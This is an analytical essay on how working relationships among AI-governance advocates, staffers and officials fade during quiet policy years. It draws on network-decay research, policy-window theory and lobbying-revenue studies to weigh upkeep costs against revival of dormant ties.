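# How relationships in AI governance decay without use, and what it costs to keep them alive

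## What governance relationships are and how they can lose value

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that governments and others use to try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. The people who work on it include officials, legislators' staff, diplomats, academics and employees of think tanks and advocacy groups. Much of what they get done depends on people they already know. An adviser who wants to change a clause in a bill needs someone on the committee who will read their email, and a government that wants to warn another about a dangerous AI system needs to know whom to call.

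Such relationships take time and money to build, and they can weaken when nobody uses them. There may be long periods when no law or agreement is achievable and a relationship produces few visible results. Advocates and the foundations that pay them then have to decide how much to spend on contacts they may not need for years. That decision should depend on how fast relationships decay, why they do, and how much of the loss is reversible.

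### What a working relationship contains

A *tie* is a working relationship between two people or two organisations through which information, help or access can pass. For example, a policy adviser at a think tank might have a tie with a legislative committee staffer, who helps to draft bills and prepares members for hearings, usually on many subjects at once. When a draft has to define which AI models it covers, the staffer rings the adviser, who answers the same afternoon and explains which companies the definition would miss. The staffer gets free expertise, and the adviser gets a say in the wording while it can still change.

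Two allied advocacy groups have another kind of tie. They share drafts, divide up meetings with legislators, sign each other's letters, and warn each other before doing anything in public that would embarrass the other. If one group knows child-safety campaigners and the other knows national security officials, and those circles otherwise never meet, the tie is also a *bridge*, meaning that it connects circles with few or no other links. Losing a bridge does more harm than losing one of many acquaintances in the same circle, because it leaves the two circles with little or no way to reach each other.

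Two governments may hold a standing dialogue on AI, such as the one the United States and China have reopened. Their delegations meet on a schedule, work through an agenda and get to know each other's limits. Diplomats call talks between governments *Track I*, and unofficial talks between experts or former officials *Track II*.

All these relationships involve contact, trust, shared understanding and access to power. Contact means that each side knows how to reach the other and expects an answer. Trust means that each side expects the other to keep confidences and not slant the facts. Shared understanding means that the two sides have learned each other's vocabulary and constraints. A staffer then doesn't have to explain again why the committee chair will never accept a new agency, and two delegations don't have to spend their first day working out what each means by "safety". Access to power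 comes from a person's post and mostly stays with the post when that person leaves.

A relationship often doesn't lose all of this at once. A staffer who leaves for a law firm may still take the adviser's calls and give honest advice, but can no longer change a bill. The staffer's successor has that power but no reason to pick the adviser's name out of a full inbox. Two groups that quarrel over whether to accept a weak bill may keep meeting every week but no longer trust each other. When a government suspends a dialogue, official contact stops that day, but the delegates' understanding of each other can last much longer, which is one argument for holding Track II talks during the suspension.

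An *active tie* is one in regular use. A *dormant tie* is one whose parties have been out of touch for a long time (three years or more in the main study of such ties) but could resume contact. Because they could, a long silence is weak evidence that a tie is gone. *Reactivation* means bringing a dormant tie or channel back into use.

### A stock that wears out

An organisation with many ties can treat them roughly as an accountant treats machines: as a stock that wears out a little each year and needs spending to hold its level. In symbols:

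K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + I(t)

Here K(t) is the number of usable relationships at the start of year t, and δ (delta) is the *depreciation rate*, the share of these relationships that becomes unusable each year. I(t) is new investment, the number of relationships the organisation adds or rescues during the year.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has 100 usable relationships and δ is 0.2. If it does nothing, it has 80 after one year, 64 after two, 51 after three and 33 after five. To stay at 100, it needs I = δK = 0.2 × 100 = 20 replacements or rescues every year. If it manages only ten a year, it drifts down towards 50, where it also loses ten a year. If δ were 0.1, the same ten a year would hold the full 100. A modest error in δ therefore makes a large difference to the budget.

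Several processes contribute to δ. Familiarity fades when people stop talking. *Turnover*, the movement of people out of the posts that made them useful contacts, removes access even if the friendship survives. Coalitions break up, often because members disagree about whether to accept a compromise. Governments suspend official channels, sometimes over disputes unrelated to the subject of the talks.

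*Upkeep* is the time and money that people spend to keep existing relationships usable while those relationships are producing no policy result. It can stop only part of depreciation, and that part is called *preventable decay*. Upkeep cannot, for example, keep a staffer in a job after the member loses an election. If 8 of the 20 yearly losses came from fading familiarity and 12 from people leaving their posts, upkeep could prevent at most 8, and the group would still have to find 12 new contacts. This split directly affects any choice between upkeep and building new relationships.

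The equation is crude. It counts a committee's chief counsel and a junior researcher as one relationship each, and it spreads losses evenly, although turnover tends to be concentrated in particular years. A group that starts with 100 contacts and loses 5% in each of two ordinary years, then 45% in an election year, ends with about 50, almost the same as the 51 left after three years of steady 20% losses. But at the end of the second year it has 90 usable contacts, compared with 64 in the steady case. The number of contacts a group can use therefore depends heavily on when in the political cycle it needs them.

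### Policy windows and quiet years

The standard account of why that need arises so unevenly comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book on the US federal government by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams that run more or less separately. The problem stream consists of the troubles that hold policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, specialists slowly work out proposals. The politics stream provides the motive and opportunity to act, and it shifts with elections, changes of administration and swings of national mood. Major change needs all three to meet. A *policy window* is the short period when they can meet and a law or agreement that was out of reach becomes possible.

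The streams move at very different speeds. Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that attention jumps from issue to issue, while a proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. Kingdon called part of this work "softening up", in which one person floats an idea, others object and amend it, and in time enough of them find it acceptable. This takes longer than a policy window stays open, so the advocates Kingdon describes "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

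Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can exploit them (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). *Punctuated Equilibrium* explains a related theory, in which decision-makers ignore most issues because they cannot consider them all at once, so most policies stay the same for long periods between short bursts of change. *Quiet years*, the years between policy windows when advocates cannot expect a law or agreement, are therefore normal in policy work. A funder who judged an advocacy group by the laws passed in those years would learn very little about the group.

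Relationships matter at two points in Kingdon's account. The first is softening up, which happens among people who talk to one another, and for which Cairney advises forming coalitions and working through networks. The second is when a window opens and someone has to get a proposal to the right official quickly. If the earlier group with 100 relationships and a δ of 0.2 stopped investing for four quiet years, it would have 41 left. To be back at 100 a year later, it would have to add 67 that year, and the window may close before then.

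Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics by Michael Howlett, which found that elections were the most frequent source of policy windows. Elections also move people out of their posts, so the event that creates an opening can remove the contacts an advocate would need to use it. An advocate who built relationships only with one party's staff may have no one to call when the window opens.

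Kingdon's account has limits. He based it on Washington, where the political system is so large that a lone advocate mostly has to wait for a policy window to open. Cairney finds that advocates in smaller settings can sometimes create the opportunity themselves, as they did with healthcare reform within London. They can also take a proposal to a friendlier institution, or import one that policymakers in another country have already got used to, so foreign contacts can be useful at home. Windows can also open in one capital during a year when another is quiet. An open window doesn't guarantee that a specific policy will follow. British policymakers enthusiastically adopted "prevention", meaning earlier intervention in people's lives, but had limited discussion of how to deliver it.

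### Government interest in AI safety, 2023 to 2026

AI policy has been through a steep fall and rise of this kind within about three years. In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit. By February 2025, when the same series of meetings came to Paris, it was called the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, which Jess Whittlestone wrote after the Paris meeting, opens with this contrast. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of competition as possible causes, and treats such swings as inevitable.

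She proposes three responses. One is for advocates to try to raise interest with better arguments, aimed at decision-makers or at a public that will put pressure on them. This assumes that important people would care more if they knew more, which she calls reasonable but limited. It also depends on officials who will still meet about an unfashionable subject.

Advocates can instead take the level of interest as fixed and look for measures that reduce AI risk while serving goals a government already has. Her examples are AI-assisted vaccine development, which could limit the harm from an engineered pathogen; more government capacity to track what AI systems can do, which also helps an innovation or security agenda; and preparation for crises such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. She insists that the other goal be genuine, since advocates who promote safety measures under false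 pretences give up their integrity. Though she does not discuss it, this approach also helps maintain relationships, because the work gives advisers and officials a real reason to keep talking.

Whittlestone's third response is to prepare for the upturn, for example by writing blueprints for regulation that has no chance today. A blueprint can be stored until then, but the people who would have to receive it may have left their posts, so this plan depends more than the other two on relationships surviving without use. She would like to see all three responses pursued at once, and thinks that would take coordination among many organisations.

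She also thought that interest might pick up within months, perhaps after an AI-related incident, but it took somewhat longer. In September 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that US lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals after high-profile cyber incidents raised fears that developers could lose control of their most advanced models. Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic. The same month, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) still described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation.

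Trump then partly changed his position. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is meant to implement a nonbinding accord between the White House and six leading AI developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and there are January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Twenty months earlier, the same administration's vice president had dismissed the subject in Paris. The position changed without an election, and an adviser who had kept in touch with the administration's officials while they were indifferent could have had someone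 to call in October.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, in remarks published on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach a deal in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

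Congress has gone further, though only in proposed bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress by 4 December. They write that vague calls for action had become concrete bill text within a few months. Kingdon's account would lead us to expect this speed, which leaves little time for introductions. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them also shows how a relationship can weaken without ending. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Obernolte is not formally on the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

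None of the three bills is law. In Kingdon's terms, the problem has policymakers' attention and the proposals exist, but the politics are doubtful. Only one of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer. Whatever the new Congress passes must also survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute that opposes heavy regulation. The policy window may close before any of the bills becomes law.

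About nineteen months passed between the Paris summit and the revival in Congress. At a δ of 0.2, a group that made no effort to maintain its 100 relationships in that time would still have had about 70 of them. A contact it last spoke to in Paris would not yet have counted as dormant under the three-year test. Whether real ties fade at anything like that rate would have to be measured.

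## How fast personal ties fade, and how much survives to be revived

*Dormant Ties* (Levin, Walter and Murnighan, 2011) disputes a long-held assumption among sociologists who study networks, that a relationship dies if nobody maintains it. It quotes James Coleman, who wrote in 1990 that social relationships "die out if not maintained", and Ronald Burt, who wrote that they die of natural causes unless someone makes an effort. It also notes that Burt wavered. He elsewhere called some neglected relationships "sleepers ready to wake", and wrote that when events pull friends apart, the friendship goes into remission.

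If unused ties disappear, a group with 100 contacts and four quiet years ahead has to keep talking to everyone or start again later. If the ties only go dormant, the group could save its money and call its contacts when a policy window opens. The best measurements come from bankers, students, academics and business executives, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a committee staffer.

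### Bankers who stopped naming each other

Burt (2012), in *Network Structure of Advantage*, reports on four years of annual reviews inside a large financial organisation. Each year, employees who were eligible for a bonus picked from a roster the colleagues with whom they had had frequent and substantive business contact, and rated how good each one was to work with. That produced 46,231 evaluations. Burt counted a relationship as decayed if an employee picked a colleague one year but not the next.

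He compared bridges, where the two people had no mutual contacts, with what he calls strongly embedded relationships, where they had six or more. In their first year, 92% of the bridges and 53% of the embedded relationships decayed, meaning they were gone by the next review.

Burt's figure of nine in ten bridges vanishing within a year applies only to bridges in their first year, though people often quote it without that qualification. The gap between bridges and embedded relationships narrowed as the relationships got older, and had almost disappeared after the third year. So an adviser who has known an official in an unfamiliar ministry for five years has no reason to expect a 90% chance of losing the tie within a year, though one who met the official at a conference last spring has more reason to worry.

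Burt attributes the pattern to trust. When two people have many mutual contacts, each would soon hear about the other's bad behaviour, and so would everyone else. Both know this, so they behave well, and the relationship survives its awkward early stage. Across a bridge, there are no mutual contacts to report bad behaviour, and each person is quicker to ask what they are getting out of the relationship. After a couple of years, the two people have enough experience of each other that they no longer need the reassurance mutual contacts provide.

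The ratings fit this account. Burt tested whether mutual contacts made an employee more likely to cite a colleague as good or outstanding the following year. The effect was very strong for relationships in their first year, with a test statistic of 9.97 (anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance). The statistic fell to 2.54 in the second year and 0.81 in the third, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If policy contacts behave the same way, a mutual acquaintance who can vouch for both sides helps most in the first year.

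Burt counted a relationship as decayed if neither banker cited the other at the next review. Two bankers who spend a year on a merger, get on well, and then move to different deals may not cite each other, though either would happily take the other's call. More than half of the new relationships between people with six or more mutual contacts decayed by this measure within a year, and surely most of those people hadn't become strangers. The 92% is better read as the rate at which new bridges drop out of active use, which puts an upper limit on the rate at which they become useless.

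Burt's data also show that a banker's reputation can outlast direct contact. He measured reputation as the average rating from colleagues and compared it from one year to the next. The correlation was 0.73 when the colleagues who rated a banker were closely connected to one another, but only 0.09 when they had no contact with one another, so one year's reputation barely predicted the next. Burt concludes that people keep a reputation going by talking about someone, and can do so whether or not they are in touch with that person.

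An adviser who knows four staffers on one committee may therefore still have a name there after a silent year, because the staffers talk to each other. An adviser who knows one staffer on each of four committees gets no such help. (This holds for bad names as well. Poor reputations were just as stable as good ones.)

### Why phone records point the other way

Using phone data, Ding Lyu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Investigating and modeling the dynamics of long ties* (2022). Ties between distant parts of a network were more likely to persist than other ties. If that held everywhere, advocates would not need to worry about losing these ties.

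The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different definitions of a tie. In Burt's bank, a tie is frequent business contact that an employee reports having had over the past year, and much of that contact depends on who is working on which deal. In phone records, two people have a tie if they call each other. People who do so without sharing any friends have already shown that they will make the effort to stay in touch, and they may well be old schoolfriends or relatives who now live in different cities. The long ties in a phone network therefore probably include many old ones, and Burt found that old bridges last about as well as old embedded relationships.

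The tie between an adviser and an official falls somewhere between that of colleagues assigned to the same deal and that of friends who ring each other for pleasure. They talk when a bill, a consultation or an incident gives them a reason to, which happens less often in quiet years.

Formal obligation can keep two people in contact even if they have no colleagues in common, as it does for some managers and their bosses. *Contingent bridge supervision* describes earlier work by Burt and Wang on such managers. They had more impersonal and distant relations with their bosses than managers who shared a dense circle of colleagues with their boss, but they performed no better or worse. A standing monthly call between a think tank and a ministry might similarly keep the tie usable without making anyone close.

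### What happens to closeness when contact falls

Burt's method records only whether a tie is present or absent, but Roberts and Dunbar (2015), in *Managing Relationship Decay*, measured how much ties weakened. They recruited 30 pupils in their last year of school in a large English city, 25 of whom completed the 18-month study. These 25 listed all their living relatives and every friend with whom they felt they had some personal relationship, 1,291 people in total. In months 1, 9 and 18, they rated how close they felt to each person from 1 to 10, and recorded how many days had passed since their last contact and what kinds of things they had done together.

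The pupils left school in month 4. Eleven moved away to university, eight went to university in their home city, and six stayed and worked. The median time since a student had last been in touch with an old friend rose from 1 day at the start to over 22 days by month 9 and 27 days by month 18.

Closeness to friends fell as well, while closeness to relatives rose. Roberts and Dunbar also looked at each student's inner circle, the people the student would turn to in severe distress or whose death would be devastating. Of the 142 friends who started in that circle, 69 were still in it 18 months later, against 102 of 145 relatives. For friends, that is equivalent to a steady loss of about 38% a year, although most of the change happened in the first nine months. Friends who dropped out of the inner circle were usually still friends, so 38% is the rate at which ties weakened and would be far too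 high as an estimate of how many became unusable.

Neither a long friendship nor a place in the inner circle protected against falling closeness. This seems to conflict with Burt's finding that older relationships last better. One possible explanation is that the students all lost the place that had brought them together, in the same month, while Burt's bankers kept working for the same firm. Age may protect a tie only while something keeps bringing the two people into contact. If so, advocates would have to worry about old contacts as well as new ones when a committee winds up or a summit series ends.

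Closeness declined less when friends made an effort. Talking more often helped most among the young women, while doing things together helped most among the young men. *The costs of family and friends* (2011), which followed 25 students through the same transition (very probably the same 25), found that friendships suffered more than family ties when contact and shared activities declined. Working relationships are presumably more like friendships in this respect, since an official has no family loyalty to an adviser who stops calling.

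The students in Roberts and Dunbar's study chose which friends to keep up with, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People may stop ringing a friend because they already feel less close. An experiment that randomly assigned students to ring some old friends and ignore others would settle the matter.

Roberts and Dunbar found no detectable difference in closeness to old friends between university students who moved away and those who stayed in the city. But students who had added more new friends by month 9 lost more closeness to their old ones over the following nine months. Students rated their new friends about as highly as their old ones (4.88 and 4.82 on average), so the new friends weren't just casual acquaintances. Roberts and Dunbar think time is the constraint. Hours spent on one person are not available for another, which limits how many relationships anyone can keep at a given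 level of closeness.

An advocacy group has the same problem. If it responds to an election by sending the same two staff to meet forty new offices, they will have less time for their existing contacts. Some of those older ties will weaken as a result, and a count of new meetings won't show the loss.

The study measured emotional closeness in a tiny sample of teenagers, whereas a staffer wants accurate answers and discretion from a policy adviser. We can't tell from this study whether those fade more slowly than affection.

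### Why some working relationships continue

In *Ties That Last* (2013), Dahlander and McFarland studied research collaboration, which is closer to policy work. They used Stanford University records from 1993 to 2007 to see which academics wrote papers or applied for grants together, and which of these pairs did so again. They wanted to know whether the things that bring collaborators together also keep them together.

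The factors that start a collaboration are mostly different from those that sustain it. Dahlander and McFarland found that new collaborations formed when people who didn't know each other spotted desirable or matching traits in a potential partner. Collaborations continued when partners reflected on the quality of their relationship and their shared experience. Someone who has already written a grant application with you has much better information about you than a stranger, who can judge only by credentials and appearances. Dahlander and McFarland conclude that an organisation needs different activities to sustain relationships from those it uses to create them.

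A reception for congressional staff is a good way to meet many people quickly, but it gives an adviser and a staffer who already know each other little to build on. Working through the definitions in a draft bill together would give them more, because each would learn whether the other is reliable. This suggests that some upkeep in quiet years should consist of small pieces of real work. Such work is harder to find when no bill is moving, although Whittlestone's suggestion of projects that also serve a government's other goals would provide some.

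Collaborations also persist out of habit. Dahlander and McFarland review research on ties between organisations which found that people often stay in an existing arrangement for this reason, even when better partners are available. A long-lived tie is therefore not always a valuable one. For example, a think tank's staff may have kept meeting the same friendly official for ten years only because they enjoy the meetings.

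They also say that ties across departments are hard to sustain because the two sides have frames of reference that don't easily fit together and because, following Burt, there are fewer people to share the work of maintaining the tie. Stanford's research centres exist partly to address this by giving people from different departments a common project and sometimes money. A coalition that wants its child-safety and national-security members to stay in touch could do the same.

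### Two decay curves that meet after four years

The equation for a stock of relationships in the previous section used a single depreciation rate δ, so a contact made last month was as likely to lapse as one made ten years ago. Burt's results suggest that the rate depends on age. Write δ₁ for the share of ties lost in their first year, δ₂ for the share of the survivors lost in their second, and so on. The share of an original group still usable after t years is then

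S(t) = (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δₜ)

If all the rates are equal, this reduces to (1 − δ)ᵗ, the steady decline used before.

Two hypothetical advocacy groups each make 100 new contacts and then do nothing to maintain them. The first loses 20% every year. The second loses 40% in the first year, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 5% a year after that. These rates are invented, and much lower than Burt's.

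| Years since the contacts were new | Usable contacts, constant 20% loss | Usable contacts, falling loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 64 | 48 |
| 3 | 51 | 43 |
| 4 | 41 | 41 |
| 5 | 33 | 39 |
| 10 | 11 | 30 |

After four years both groups have 41 contacts, but the first is losing them faster. Someone who counted only at the start and after four years would miss this difference. In the fifth year the first group loses another 8 contacts and the second loses only 2. After ten years the second has nearly three times as many left.

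The two groups should also think differently about replacing contacts. For the first, a new contact is as good as an old one, because either has an 80% chance of lasting another year. For the second, a contact that has lasted four years has a 95% chance of lasting another year, while a new one has a 60% chance. If the second group replaces ten of these older contacts with new ones, it can expect to have six of the ten left after a year, compared with nine or ten if it had kept the old ones.

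A group that measured its losses only in the first year would also get the wrong answer. If it lost 40 of its 100 contacts that year and assumed the 40% rate would continue, it would expect to have 13 left after four years, when it would really have 41. Quoting Burt's 92% as a general rate for bridges is a more extreme version of this mistake. At a constant loss of 92% a year, a group with 100 bridges would have fewer than one left after two years.

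A falling loss rate doesn't prove that ties get stronger, because the rate also falls when fragile ties lapse first and leave the solid ones behind. Suppose that of 100 new contacts, 50 are fragile and lapse at 90% a year, 50 are solid and lapse at 10%, and none ever changes type. After one year, 5 fragile and 45 solid contacts are left, so the group has lost 50%. It loses 18% of the remainder in the second year and 11% in the third.

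How a group should maintain its ties depends on whether ties grow stronger with age or fragile ones just end sooner. If ties grow stronger, keeping a new one going through its first two years brings a lasting improvement. If fragile ties just end sooner, extra attention to them mostly postpones their loss, and the group would do better to find out early which contacts are solid. Burt argues that ties grow stronger because two people gradually learn to trust each other without mutual friends. His figures fit either explanation, and probably both are true.

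### Calling people after three years of silence

Levin and colleagues studied how valuable ties still are after they go dormant. They point out that adults accumulate thousands of ties but actively maintain no more than one or two hundred, so nearly all of most people's ties are dormant.

The researchers asked 224 executives in four business-school classes, three in the United States and one in Canada, to contact two people they had been out of touch with for at least three years, one they had once been close to and one they had known only slightly. The executives were to ask both people for information or advice on a major work project that mattered to their own careers. For comparison, each executive also rated two current contacts, normally one close and one distant, whom the researchers drew at random from a list of people the executive had already consulted about the project. In all,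 129 of the 224 executives completed both surveys.

The average ratings were as follows, where higher is better.

| Type of contact | Useful knowledge | New insights | Trust | Shared perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, close | 5.63 | 5.07 | 5.86 | 5.80 |
| Current, distant | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Dormant, once close | 5.70 | 5.72 | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| Dormant, once distant | 5.59 | 5.93 | 4.50 | 4.71 |

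The dormant contacts were about as useful as close current ones and more useful than distant current ones, largely because they offered new insights. They had kept learning during the three or more years out of touch, and knew things that the executive's usual circle did not.

Trust had faded somewhat. The executives trusted dormant contacts who had once been close less than their close current contacts, but still much more than distant ones. Shared perspective, meaning similar goals, language and ways of thinking, held up better, and Levin and colleagues detected no loss after adjusting for other differences between the contacts. They had no measurements from before contact stopped, so they had to assume that the dormant relationships had once been like the executives' current close ones.

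The executives also spent less time on the revived contacts. The study reports time as an average logarithm of minutes. If those are base-10 logarithms, as the other figures imply, a typical close current contact took about three hours, a formerly close dormant contact took 78 minutes, and a formerly distant one took just under an hour. Part of the difference is probably because the executives had already been working on their projects for a median of four months, which gave current contacts longer to accumulate hours, while the revived contacts had about a month.

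Levin and colleagues counted a contact as dormant after three years of silence. They admit that this cutoff was arbitrary, but chose it because people who see each other at an annual conference are still in touch. When they compared contacts silent for three years with contacts silent for longer, they found no difference in how useful the reconnection was. If that is right, most of the harm from silence occurs by the third year, and a fourth or fifth year adds little. However, they didn't publish this analysis, and with roughly 250 revived contacts they could easily have missed a modest decline.

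### Did the executives just pick the good ones?

One objection is that the executives chose whom to call for the course assignment, and many told the researchers that they had picked people who were likely to respond.

Levin and colleagues tried to meet this objection with a second group. They asked 116 more executives to list ten dormant contacts in order of preference, then to call their first choice and one the researchers picked at random from the other nine. Ninety-five executives reported back, on 174 contacts. If the executives had been choosing their most useful contacts first, usefulness should have dropped further down the list, but the correlation between rank and usefulness was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Contacts ranked eighth to tenth were about as useful as those ranked first to third.

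The test suggests that people are poor at guessing which of their old contacts will be useful, so an advocacy group that needs help quickly should call further down its list than feels natural. But even the tenth name on an executive's list of ten was one of the ten best prospects out of possibly thousands. The test didn't measure how useful the five-hundredth would be, or the people the executives had forgotten entirely.

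Hardly any of the reconnections in the main study went badly. One executive found that an old contact had been angry for years about something the two had never discussed. Another had an emotional conversation, "as if we had been talking regularly for the past seven years", but learned nothing useful for the project. Levin and colleagues don't claim that ties that ended in a quarrel can be revived as easily. In AI policy, groups that fell out over a compromise bill may have such ties.

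### From advice to political help

The harder problem is that these executives wanted advice, which takes an hour to give and is rather flattering to be asked for. An adviser who calls a staffer when a policy window opens often wants a bigger favor, such as a change to a clause, a meeting with the member, or a warning that the other side is about to act. If the adviser turns out to be wrong or indiscreet, the staffer suffers for it.

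So trust should matter more for political help than it did for the executives' projects, and trust is what had faded. The executives trusted dormant contacts who had never been close much less than the others, yet found them nearly as useful, because a fresh idea is useful even from someone you don't know well. But a staffer asked to amend a bill needs to trust the person asking. The result for once-distant contacts therefore probably applies poorly to governance, while the result for once-close contacts probably applies somewhat better.

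The insights that made dormant contacts so valuable are only part of what an adviser needs. They would be very useful to an adviser who has been out of touch with a ministry for three years and wants to know how its officials now think about AI. They help less when the adviser already knows what to propose and needs someone with the power to act on it. A dormant contact who has changed jobs may no longer have that power.

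Memory is also likely to be one-sided. The executives mostly called people who would remember them, but a legislative staffer may meet several hundred advocates in a session and forget one who remembers the relationship warmly. The executives also had about a month to reconnect, while negotiators in the last days of a bill may give an adviser an afternoon.

But reviving even a few ties can be very valuable if they connect otherwise separate groups. Levin and colleagues suggest that two groups that look unconnected on a map of current contacts may have many dormant ties between them. A child-safety organisation and a national-security think tank may appear to have no connection even though two of their staff once shared an office. Looking for such pairs costs little and should come before paying for introductions.

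Burt's findings and those of Levin and colleagues are compatible, because Burt counted how many ties went out of use and Levin and colleagues looked at what remained in some that had. The two can go into one formula. Let s be the share of active ties that lapse in a year, and r the share of lapsed ties that a group could revive in time to use them. The share it really loses is then

δ = s(1 − r)

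For new bridges, Burt's figure for s, the share that lapse, is 92%. If a group could revive 80% of the lapsed ones, its true loss would be 0.92 × 0.2, or about 18%, close to the 20% in the earlier examples. If it could revive only 30%, the loss would be 64%. The loss therefore depends mostly on r, the share of lapsed ties that can be revived, and none of these studies measured r for policy contacts. Levin and colleagues' study of executives can't be used to estimate it, because the executives picked people they expected to answer.

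A group could roughly estimate how fast its own ties fade by drawing thirty names at random from its contact list of four years ago, writing to all of them with a small but real request, and counting how many replied and how many helped. This would take perhaps two days of someone's time, and a funder would learn more from it about that group's ties than from the data on bankers.

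## What is lost when contacts change jobs or lose power

A staffer who leaves a committee can stay on warm terms with an adviser for years, but no longer has the power to change a bill. We can learn little about the size of this loss from the research on bankers, students and executives, because none of it measured the power that comes with a post. Lobbying provides better evidence, because US law requires lobbyists to disclose what their clients pay, and many lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress. If such a lobbyist's revenue falls when the old boss leaves office, the drop is a rough measure of what clients were paying for the boss's position.

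### When a senator leaves office

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator saw their revenue fall by 24% when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting.

Lobbyists often argue that clients pay them more for their knowledge of policy and government than for their contacts. This is hard to test, because a lobbyist who used to be a Senate aide has both. A senator's departure separates the two, because the senator's former aide still knows as much about tax law and Senate procedure but no longer has a contact with a vote.

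One worry is that weaker aides might have worked for weaker senators and both were already in decline, in which case the lobbyist's revenue would have been falling before the senator left. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2010) answered, in a column on an earlier draft, that revenue fell too abruptly at the senator's exit for this to be the explanation. The draft also reports the same sharp drop in a separate analysis of a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

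The typical lobbyist lost about $177,000 a year, which at 24% implies earlier revenue of roughly $740,000 a year. The column reports that the effect lasted at least three years. It also describes a graph in which revenue fell by around 50% just after the senator left and recovered only a little over the next five half-year periods. The column doesn't explain why this drop is about twice the average estimate, so the published 24% is the safer number. Some of the lobbyists quit lobbying after their senator left. If they had the most to lose, 24% is too low.

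The loss grew with the senator's seniority and committee positions, and a summary by the Cato Institute lists Appropriations, Senate Finance and the House's Ways and Means among the committees where it was largest. An earlier draft, also titled *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found a similar effect for former aides to House members, but only if the member had been senior or had sat on an important committee. So an advocacy group with one contact in each office loses much more when a committee chair retires than when a second-term member does.

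The 24% drop in revenue follows one fairly rare event, a former boss leaving the Senate, so it is not an annual depreciation rate. If 7% of senators left each year, a lobbyist with one former boss in the Senate could expect to lose 0.07 × 0.24, or about 1.7% of revenue a year, from such departures. The 24% also reflects an unusually strong tie, since few advisers know any official as well as an aide knows a former employer.

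The design measures the effect of losing slightly more than one friendship. When senators leave, their aides lose their jobs too, so the lobbyist may lose a whole office of contacts. Knowledge of which amendments a particular senator would never accept also loses almost all its value once that senator leaves. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, distinguishes this familiarity with individual legislators from policy expertise, which any lobbyist can acquire.

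Draca (2012) concedes in *The revolving door* that the research on lobbyists' revenue contains no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money, though he thinks they would hardly have paid without expecting a return. He also calls the connection between an aide and a senator "perishable", and suggests that an aide has a reason to move into lobbying while the senator is still in office. An advocacy group that hires a former aide for access should therefore ask how long the aide's old boss is likely to stay in office.

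### What the other 76% consists of

The average lobbyist kept 76% of their revenue. That share reflects their other contacts as well as their expertise, because an aide who spends years in the Senate gets to know many people besides the senator.

The political scientist Joshua McCrain measured some of these other contacts by identifying everyone with whom a lobbyist had ever shared an office as a congressional aide, as he describes in LegBranch's *Cashing In On Connections*. He concluded that relationships with other staff were the most valuable asset a former aide could bring to lobbying. Old colleagues move to other offices and committees, so a lobbyist can keep many of these contacts after the senator has gone. Some clients probably also stay out of habit.

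Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tried to separate contacts from expertise across the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They couldn't observe who talked to whom, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. They measured expertise by how narrow a range of issues a lobbyist worked on.

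Lobbyists earned a premium for both their contacts and their expertise in an issue, but more consistently for their contacts. Lobbyists associated with a party also earned more while that party was in power. Specialists earned no more when their issue became prominent in Congress. Instead, lobbyists who had not specialised in the issue started working on it.

Anyone who has worked on AI policy for a decade may find that last result familiar. Now that Congress is considering serious AI bills, a staffer looking for help has plenty of people to choose from. Newcomers may have better contacts than the specialists, so the staffer may not call someone with years of expertise.

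Still, a premium reflects scarcity as well as usefulness. Clients may pay more for contacts because expertise is easier to find, which is how Bertrand and her colleagues interpret their results. A staffer who has to define a frontier model within days needs someone who understands the subject, even if the market pays little for that expertise.

Expertise may also hold its value better when power passes to the other party. Politicians were mostly connected to lobbyists from their own party, but among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, the experts were more likely than the others to belong to the opposite party. Bertrand and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that politicians go to experts for information. It suggests that an adviser whose main asset is technical knowledge is more likely to be useful to the next chair, whatever the chair's party.

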